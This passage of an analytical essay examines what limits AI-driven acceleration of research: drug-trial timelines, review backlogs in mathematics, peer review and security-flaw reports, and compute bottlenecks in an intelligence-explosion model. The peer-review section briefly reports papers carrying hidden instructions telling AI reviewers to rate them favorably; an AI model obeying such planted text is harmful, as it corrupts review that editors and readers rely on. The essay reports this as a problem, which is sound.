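| Preclinical tests, mostly in animals | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Total | 13.5 | 16 |
| Total with instant discovery | 9 | 11.5 |
| Speed-up | 1.5 | 1.4 |

This overstates how much time AI could save, since discovery includes a lot of bench work. Even so, the saving is only a third of the time with the older figures and 28% with the newer ones.

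The average time from the start of Phase 1 trials to approval also rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). That increase of 1.1 years is about a quarter of the time that making drug discovery instant would save.

The increase came from slower patient recruitment and longer gaps between trials, not from slower biology. Recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between trials, when a company decides whether to continue and prepares the next trial, grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). These gaps had already added 17 months to a typical program in 2024, according to Roland's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). Much of the work in them is planning and paperwork, so AI could probably shorten them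 more easily than the trials themselves.

### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib is the most advanced test of how much time AI saves in practice. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company's AI identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019. Getting from there to a molecule ready for preclinical testing took 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. That is a third of the 4.5 years in the table.

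According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the first Phase 3 patient received a dose in September 2026, nearly seven years after the target was discovered. The company's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the early work but afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's planned dates, which put approval in September 2030 and divide the remaining four years as follows.

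| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | 26 |
| Treating and following the last patient for 52 weeks | 12 |
| Analyzing the results | 1 |
| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Regulatory review | 6 |
| Total | 48 |

Watching the disease takes only 12 of the 48 months. Instant analysis and paperwork would save at most four months. Recruitment takes more than half the time because the company expects to use about 50 hospitals and clinics, each enrolling only about one patient every four months. Doubling the number of sites, with each recruiting at the same rate, would bring approval forward by 13 months if there are enough patients and specialists nearby.

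On this schedule, rentosertib would go from target to approval in about 10.7 years. The 2010 averages add up to 10.5 years if discovery is cut to 18 months. So AI saved about three years in discovery, and the later steps are taking about as long as usual.

Insilico also saved time in China by going straight from a Phase 2a trial to Phase 3, without the larger Phase 2b trial that often comes between them (Citeline, *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*). In the Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air after 12 weeks than at the start (Insilico Medicine, 2026). That is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients across four groups, so Phase 3 is riskier than it would be after a Phase 2b trial.

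### Latency and throughput

Research can produce many results even when each one takes years, because the wait only postpones the gain from running more projects. Suppose drug companies start trials of 100 drugs a year, each drug takes ten years, and ten of each year's drugs succeed. AI then helps the companies find 1,000 equally good candidates a year, and they test them all. Each drug still takes ten years, so approvals stay at ten a year for the first decade and then rise to 100. Over 30 years, patients get 2,100 new drugs instead of 300.

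Running so many trials at once would take ten times as many clinics and volunteers. The number of projects under way equals the number started each year times the years each one takes, so these companies would have 10,000 drugs in trials at any time instead of 1,000. For a disease with 3,000 willing patients, they could run only nine trials of rentosertib's size at once. Laboratory science has a similar problem. Inference Magazine estimates that running ten times as many medical experiments, with ideas no better than today's, would take about 1.4 million medical scientists in the United States instead of 146,000, plus new buildings to house them.

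Better candidates reduce this need, because fewer trials end in failure. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drug programs at small companies passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for comparable programs without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs have finished Phase 3 for a comparison. The sample is small, and Roland found no effect yet on the overall speed of development. If the Phase 1 result holds up, AI will have raised throughput in early trials without reducing latency.

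### Experiments that depend on earlier ones

Calendar time limits the pace of discovery when each experiment depends on the result of the last one. If a project needs k rounds, and each round takes t months of thinking and w months of waiting, the project takes k × (t + w) months. A project with 12 rounds, each with two months of thinking and two of waiting, takes four years. If the thinking were instant, it would still take two years. Researchers could then shorten the project further only by reducing the waits or the number of rounds.

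Researchers can often finish in fewer rounds by running more tests at the same time. Suppose an engineer wants to know how much of an additive a metal needs to resist corrosion, with 1,024 possible amounts and tests that take six months each. One test in the middle of the range rules out half of the amounts, so testing one at a time takes ten rounds, or five years. Running three evenly spaced tests at once rules out three quarters of the amounts, which cuts the search to five rounds, or two and a half years.

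| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 years |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 years |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 1 year |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 6 months |

With m tests per round and N possibilities, the number of rounds is log N / log(m + 1), rounded up. The first few tests added to each round therefore save the most time. If there are 1,024 possibilities and each round takes six months, going from one test per round to three saves two and a half years and requires five more tests in total. Going from 31 to 1,023 saves only six months and requires 961 more. Robot laboratories make the extra tests cheaper, but the search still takes at least six months because it needs at least one round.

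The engineer could do this only because all the possible amounts were known in advance. Researchers often cannot describe the next experiment until they have seen the previous result, or they need an instrument that earlier work must produce first. AI could still help by predicting results well enough to make some rounds unnecessary.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines show how far a well-funded effort can compress a sequence of steps. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus around January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days later, so instant design would have saved two days. Moderna could work so fast because scientists had spent years on the underlying technology and by 2017 had learned how to stabilize the key protein of a related coronavirus.

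The first volunteer received Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine on March 16, 2020, Phase 3 began on July 27, and US regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, 340 days after Moderna had settled the design. Vaccine makers saved most of their time by overlapping steps. Moderna began testing in people before it had finished its animal studies, and it started Phases 2 and 3 while still following the earlier volunteers. Pfizer and BioNTech combined Phases 2 and 3 in a single trial. Regulators examined data as it came in, and factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Making doses early was expensive and risky, because they would have been useless if the vaccine had failed.

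Some waiting periods in Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial were not shortened. Volunteers received their two doses 28 days apart, and regulators wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second dose. These two waits took up about three of the nearly five months between the start of Phase 3 and authorization.

The companies shortened another wait by recruiting more people. A vaccine trial has to run until enough volunteers have caught the disease. If 0.5% of unvaccinated volunteers fall ill each month and the trial needs 150 cases, a placebo group of 1,500 would take 20 months to reach that number, while a group of 15,000, about the size of Moderna's, would take two months. But more volunteers cannot shorten the interval between doses, and in December 2020 nobody could know whether protection would last a year.

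### Amodei's limits to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites the vaccines as evidence that medicine could move much faster. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is an essay on what AI could achieve if things go well. It asks how much a task gains from more intelligence and what limits the gain. Amodei lists five such limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
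- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back greatly at first but less later, because AI could help invent faster experiments or improve the trial system. He estimates that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

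Amodei bases the estimate on where he thinks progress in biology comes from. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of that progress. Since the same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, he infers that skill matters more than long experiments. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. He also thinks that most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once and make them at least ten times as fast.

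Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year. The average pace is the same, but a decade leaves time for several rounds of experiments, one after another, while a year leaves time for very few.

Amodei's case is stronger for laboratory discoveries, where a round may take weeks, than for treatments. He assumes that a drug would take about a year from start to finish and need only a few tries. A decade would then have room for ten tries in a row, compared with one at the ten years that drugs took in 2025. Inference Magazine argues that Amodei underestimates this delay. It points to semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, whose developers filed the first patents in 2008, and to a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in clinical trials. These examples don't show that development had to be so slow. For instance,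 the European Medicines Agency gave the malaria vaccine RTS,S a favorable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization waited for pilot programs before recommending wide use in 2021.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. This is partly right, since more effective drugs can be tested faster, but even their trials can take years. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. In rentosertib's trial that would mean 80 patients instead of 320, and at the same rate of recruitment the time to approval would fall from four years to about two years and five months. Cancer research offers some evidence. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that drugs for patients whose tumors had a matching biological feature spent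 a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Regulatory review took about six months for both.

Amodei also argues that the COVID-19 vaccines should have taken about two months rather than nine. Two months from the first injection would have left time for the two doses and a month of follow-up. Regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels or on a trial that deliberately infected volunteers.

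### Ways to shorten the wait

Adaptive trials are one of several shortcuts that would help make Amodei's timetable possible. Researchers review the data while the trial is running and adjust the trial, for instance by dropping a dose that does not work. A seamless trial runs two phases as one, which removes the gap between them. A Tufts University study cited by Clinical Trials Arena found that the gap between Phases 2 and 3 averaged 17 months. About 19% of trials that started in 2024 used adaptive or other novel designs, according to Roland.

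Researchers who check the data several times during an adaptive trial have to set a stricter threshold for success in advance. If they check for a benefit five times and accept any result that would occur by chance only 5% of the time, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of passing. Adaptive trials also need outcomes that arrive quickly. If rentosertib's trial recruits at a steady rate, it will be month 25 before half of the patients have completed 52 weeks. By then, recruitment will be almost over and there will be little left to adapt.

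More sensitive measurements can shorten a trial even when the outcome is slow. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis lose lung function gradually, and random variation between readings hides small differences. If that variation were the main source of error and a better measurement halved it, the trial would need only 80 patients instead of 320, saving almost 20 months of recruitment. Researchers could instead keep all 320 patients and follow them for six months rather than a year, but this would save only six months. Either way, they would first have to show that the new measurement tracks how well patients breathe and how long they live. A trial of 80 people would also reveal little about uncommon side effects.

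Simulations could replace some experiments altogether, as AlphaFold did with much of the slow work of growing protein crystals. Inference Magazine's writers admit that they probably would not have foreseen this in 2014. A simulation of the human body is much harder to check. Organ chips, which are small devices lined with living human cells, are a partial substitute. In a 2022 study of 27 drugs, the company Emulate found that its liver chips identified 87% of the drugs that had harmed patients' livers and raised no false alarms. Emulate could run this test only because those drugs had already harmed people.

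Such models are likely to save more money than time. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about three quarters of the cost of a new drug to candidates that fail. If companies could spot those failures early, they could afford many more attempts, but a drug that works would still have to go through trials.

The shortcut with the largest proven effect is the surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Sotorasib, a lung cancer drug from Amgen, went from its first trial in 2018 to US approval in May 2021. This took about 2.8 years, compared with a median of about eight for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, according to Smith, Hart and colleagues in *Accelerating Drug Development*. Amgen ran Phases 1 and 2 as one trial, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, provisionally accepted tumor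 shrinkage, seen in about 36% of patients, as sufficient evidence. Such speed is rare. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a median development time of 7.2 years for rare-disease drugs with fast-track or breakthrough status and 8.2 years for other rare-disease drugs.

Amgen still had to show that sotorasib helps patients. In a larger trial, it delayed cancer growth by about five weeks compared with chemotherapy but did not extend survival, though many patients in the chemotherapy group later took similar drugs. In December 2023 the FDA declined to grant full approval and asked for another trial by February 2028. Firm evidence of the drug's benefit may therefore take ten years after all, although patients have had access to it in the meantime.

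Improving a surrogate can also make the real outcome worse. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. In a later large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. A surrogate worked better in HIV research. Trials in the 1990s showed that drugs that lowered the amount of virus in the blood also prevented illness and death. This validation was slow, but researchers had to do it only once, and later trials could measure the virus after months instead of counting deaths over years.

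Aging is the hardest case, since a trial that waited for people to die of old age would last decades. Amodei thinks reliable biological markers of aging may be what the field needs most. Researchers can look for them in blood samples from studies done decades ago by checking which markers predicted an early death. But as the heart drugs showed, improving a marker that predicts death does not necessarily prevent death. Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without being able to confirm it in that time.

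## Checking and reviewing results

Most checking in research takes far less time than a trial of an aging drug. It mainly requires hours or weeks of an expert's attention, as when a reviewer reads a paper, a mathematician follows a proof, or a programmer tries to reproduce a bug.

Review is a production step that takes in unchecked results and experts' time and produces accepted, corrected and rejected results. Suppose a field produces 100 papers a month, half of them sound, and its reviewers can handle 120. All 50 sound papers get through. AI then raises the number of papers to 1,000 a month, of which 100 are sound. If the reviewers pick papers at random, they check 120 a month and the other 880 join the backlog. They accept about 12 sound papers, less than a quarter as many as before, although authors are writing twice as many.

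Every paper needs its own review, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between writing and reviewing is close to 0. The field can recover by sorting papers before review, reducing the work each review takes, or discouraging weak submissions. At most journals, authors pay nothing to submit and reviewers are unpaid, so a weak paper written by AI can take reviewers more time than it took its author.

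A queue of results waiting to be checked may persist because neither people nor machines can check them any faster, because people don't trust machines' checks, or because of rules that people could change.

### Open problems solved in 2026

Mathematicians don't need physical experiments to test a proof, so AI could speed up their field without that delay. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a full year was four, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was less than 32. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, with the help of internal Claude models.

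Ranking by mentions favors famous problems, which AI companies also have the most reason to attempt. The count is therefore a poor guide to progress on the many smaller questions that mathematicians raise in their own work, and it gives a deep problem the same weight as one that is only well known. The result also depends on which list is used. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI had helped solve only three problems from five long-standing lists that year.

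Counterexamples, which are often easier to check than long proofs, do not explain the surge. According to djbinder, they made up about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. At two weeks per paper, one specialist would need about 30 years to check all 722.

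### How software checks a proof

Proof assistants can take over much of that work. Lean, the one used for most of the recent results, is a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean, and a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Translating proofs into Lean used to be the slow part, because proofs written for people skip steps that a computer needs.

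People can take months to check a proof, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive check, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles spent about a year repairing. In 2026 Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents translate a simplified version of the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They finished in 11 days, after writing 13 million lines of code and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, holds a five-year grant to formalize a proof of the theorem in Lean. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks the result shows a lot about formalization but nothing new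 about mathematics.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff checked it by directing dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many misprints and similar slips. In the most serious case, human review had missed a faulty argument in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the whole classification relied on. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true, though its published proof was wrong.

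Proof assistants can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) found that Lean's ordinary evaluator and its compiled code gave different answers about the same piece of text. Lean would accept a proof of anything from that contradiction, including a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days. Proofs that use compiled code in this way need an extra axiom, and Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard ones, so this bug could not have affected it. Lean's kernel also had a bug in 2026, and limiting the axioms does not protect against kernel bugs. Mathematicians can guard against them by checking the same proof with a second, independently written kernel.

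Automatic checking also speeds up the search for proofs, because an AI system can test each step and abandon a wrong line of reasoning early. But easy checking does not guarantee fast progress. In METR's data up to August 2026, seven measures of algorithmic performance showed no clear acceleration. One was the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which a computer can measure by playing thousands of games. METR suggests that companies may have spent less on such problems or kept their results secret.

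### What people still do in mathematics

Before a computer can check a proof, somebody has to state the problem. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many problems, some ambiguous. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). A fast solver makes this work more important, because it may find an easy answer to a badly worded question.

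The statement in Lean also has to match the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it compiles as a valid statement. Nobody could prove it in Lean, but a mistake that made the statement too weak could make a hard theorem trivial to prove.

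A mismatch between a paper and its Lean code is easier to spot when the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. This was true for about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, so readers have to check what it covers.

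How long that takes depends on the definitions. Another result in the release shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that it takes nine lines to state because Lean's main library already defined the function. The statement of the finite-groups classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. In November the mathematician who writes Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit no family. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's proof works. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to verify that the translations match the originals.

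This part of the backlog is largely a matter of trust. AI agents can compare a statement with a paper, and in the Fermat project they checked one another's statements. But copies of one model may share a misunderstanding, so mathematicians have reason to want a person or an unrelated system to check too. The work should shrink over time, because a definition needs careful checking only once and later theorems can reuse it. Axiom translated a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry with such reuse in mind, as described in Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

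Understanding a proof takes longer than checking its statement. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven experts on formal proof argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. When the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written code for a theorem about packing spheres, the mathematicians already working on the theorem found it easier to discard the code than to clean it up. The experts are more positive about two other AI results, on distances between points in the plane and on the zeros of the zeta function, because other mathematicians built on them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's release would find many new uses for them, some practical. He adds that people could also let AI understand and apply the ideas.

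AI has already started to build on its own results. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result, and a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two more of the new results. The longer a chain of unchecked results gets, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a chain has three results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 86%. Checking the proofs in Lean removes most of that risk. Human understanding therefore need not limit how many theorems AI can prove, though it still limits how much mathematicians learn from them.

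### Fields without a proof checker

No program can confirm that a biology paper is right. Reviewers judge whether the methods suit the question and whether the data support the conclusion, but they rarely repeat the experiment. Even a perfect reader cannot tell from the text whether someone contaminated a sample, so some checks require laboratory work.

The number of papers is rising quickly in some fields. On arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, submissions in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, according to METR. The 2025 average was 368 a month. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 21,575 papers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and used over 20,000 reviewers.

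Human review was unreliable before this growth. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same 882 papers. They disagreed on 23%, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In a 1990s experiment by the medical journal BMJ, reviewers found on average about two of the eight weaknesses that editors had planted in a paper.

Conferences have begun to try AI in several roles:

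- ICLR, another machine-learning conference, ran a randomized trial in 2025 in which AI commented on reviewers' drafts. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The AI made reviews better, but it did not save the reviewers any work.
- For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference gave each of about 23,000 papers a clearly labeled AI review, all within a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these to human reviews for technical accuracy. Human reviewers still judged the papers.

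Neither trial measured how many errors the AI missed. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, measured this on 83 published papers with known serious errors. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, close to the quarter that the BMJ reviewers found, though the two tests used very different kinds of error. Only about 6% of the problems o3 reported matched a known error. Some of the rest may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but an editor who had to check about 15 other reported problems for each confirmed one would save little time. Models have improved a great deal since then. The rate of false alarms will probably determine how much reviewing they can take over.

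Some reviewing remains manual because rules require it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) forbids its grant reviewers to use generative AI, mainly to keep applications confidential. A model running on the agency's own computers could address that concern. Institutions can also reduce the reviewing load by limiting submissions. Since September 2025 the NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, and that autumn arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting most review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. Such limits shorten the queue but can also keep out good work.

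AI reviews are hard to trust. In 2025, Nikkei journalists found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions telling AI systems to review them favorably. Many reviewers use AI anyway. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference. If several reviewers rely on the same model, an editor may mistake their reviews for independent opinions.

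### Reported software flaws

Checking results in software security is harder to automate than in mathematics but easier than in biology. A program can often show that a flaw exists, for instance by finding an input that crashes the software. Deciding whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, and whether a fix would break something else, usually takes more judgment.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software with its Mythos model. For open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, Claude models identify possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The software's maintainers decide whether to fix it, and users have to install any fix.

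In November, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws, which contained 37,966 findings. The ledger marked 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that in two months the total had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15.

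The figure of 217 is probably too low. On the same date, Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. VulnCheck itself had found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared the review with the dashboard, adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without any entry in the ledger. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

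Most of the findings had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidates in six months and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate them. At 1,000 reviews a month, the other 23,000 would take almost two years, and by VulnCheck's figures new findings were arriving about six times faster than that review rate. Findings also lose value while they wait. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the same flaws first.

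Changing the procedure can shorten the queue of results waiting to be checked. After Claude found a flaw in the Firefox browser, three researchers at Anthropic checked it by hand before reporting it. By the time they submitted the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each crash.

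Not every project can handle that much. Anthropic now offers direct scans to open-source projects that sign up, and VulnCheck criticizes this for leaving validation to the maintainers. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet judged the other nine. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings people have reviewed were true positives. The two results are compatible because Anthropic counts real bugs even if somebody had already reported them or maintainers chose not to fix them, while curl's maintainers judge whether a bug is a security problem in their own software.

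Many of the flaws in the backlog may do little harm. Of the 15 flaws in curl that METR linked to AI in the first half of 2026, 12 were low severity. Across all software, newly recorded flaws rose 45% from the previous half-year, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is published, so the gap may narrow. For now, ranking flaws by severity probably matters more than clearing the whole backlog.

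AI could also do more of the checking and fixing. It can reproduce crashes, and Claude wrote the proposed patch for that first Firefox flaw. But maintainers are responsible for what they release, and a bad patch to code that thousands of programs use can do more damage than a minor flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs, and according to the Atlantic Council, the volume of reports is pushing them to the limit of what they can handle. Better automated tests would let them accept routine patches with less reading, and companies that depend on the code could pay for more maintainers. Projects can also discourage weak reports. In early 2026, Curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving many worthless reports written with AI.

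## Computing power as a bottleneck in AI research

AI researchers can test many of their ideas by training a model with the new method and seeing whether it does better, which requires no referee, patient or robot laboratory. But each test takes computing power, and a company has a limited number of chips. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, cognitive labor would grow enormously while research compute (the computing power for experiments) stayed fixed. Whether progress could keep accelerating depends on the extent to which more and better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

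### From idea to training run

Developing a new AI method takes five steps: having the idea, writing the code, running experiments, analyzing the results and, if the method works, adding it to a large training run. AI now does much of the work in the middle steps. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor.

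AI has gone furthest in writing code, which was the largest category of AI agents' work at OpenAI in January. Since then, researchers have also handed over more of the work of running experiments, such as monitoring jobs and fixing technical faults. Attendance at several teams' help sessions for broken experiments fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. AI systems also already draw graphs and look for patterns across experiments, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Agents still need help with longer tasks. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

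People do more at the start and end of the research process. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output at OpenAI, where people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. AI can help with these choices. In one test, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. An automated system has also taken a paper from idea to finished text, and the paper passed peer review, though only at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower.

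Large training runs are hard to supervise because engineers rely on rules of thumb and often have to step in during a run. There is little evidence on how well AI can supervise them. Chan and colleagues note in their paper on an intelligence explosion that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Even with perfect supervision, a large run would occupy thousands of chips, often for months.

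### Faster tasks and faster projects

AI has improved very quickly at individual research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success rate on a benchmark for reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. It is much harder to measure how much faster whole projects have become.

Amdahl's law applies here too, because faster coding and analysis don't shorten the time experiments take to run. Researchers can start other projects while they wait, but once the chips are busy around the clock, faster coding only lengthens the queue for chips.

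OpenAI's figures are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had far more chips than in 2025, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest, and thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Researchers' impressions are also a poor guide. In a randomized trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge their effect.

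Estimates of how much employee productivity speeds up a whole AI project vary widely. Anthropic estimated that its Mythos model made its employees about four times as productive, and that doubling overall progress would take a gain of about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this, arguing that progress would much more than double if people really worked 40 times as fast. Its own guess is that progress would double once they worked about five times as fast, and it reads a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight.

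### Whitfill and Wu's model

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put research compute into the idea production function. A is now the quality of a company's algorithms, and research effort F combines research compute K with cognitive labor L:

dA/dt = δ · A^φ · F^λ

F = [ γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

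The parameter γ is the weight of compute in research. If compute (K) and labor (L) are both set to 1 at today's levels, a 1% increase in compute raises research effort by γ%. In a company that divides its budget well, γ is also compute's share of research spending, and labor's share is 1 − γ. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute makes up between 59% and 75% of research spending at leading AI companies, and they use two thirds as their value. Better figures are scarce. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI spending, reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training its models, but it cannot separate out the company's spending on staff.

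Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers. Cognitive labor becomes

L = H + A · C / c,

where H is the number of human researchers, C is the compute available for running AI workers and c is the compute that one AI worker needs at the start. Better algorithms let the same chips run more workers, so doubling A doubles their number. Everything except A stays fixed. Once AI workers far outnumber people, L grows in proportion to A.

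The condition for explosive growth, in which the growth rate (dA/dt divided by A) keeps rising, depends on σ:

- If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the labor term shrinks towards zero as L grows. F approaches a ceiling that depends only on K. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ−1), which rises only if **φ > 1**.
- If σ equals 1, F grows in proportion to A^(1−γ), and F^λ to A^((1−γ)λ). The growth rate is proportional to A^(φ+(1−γ)λ−1), which rises only if **φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1**.
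- If σ is above 1, the labor term comes to dominate and F grows in proportion to A itself. The growth rate is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1), which rises only if **φ + λ > 1**.

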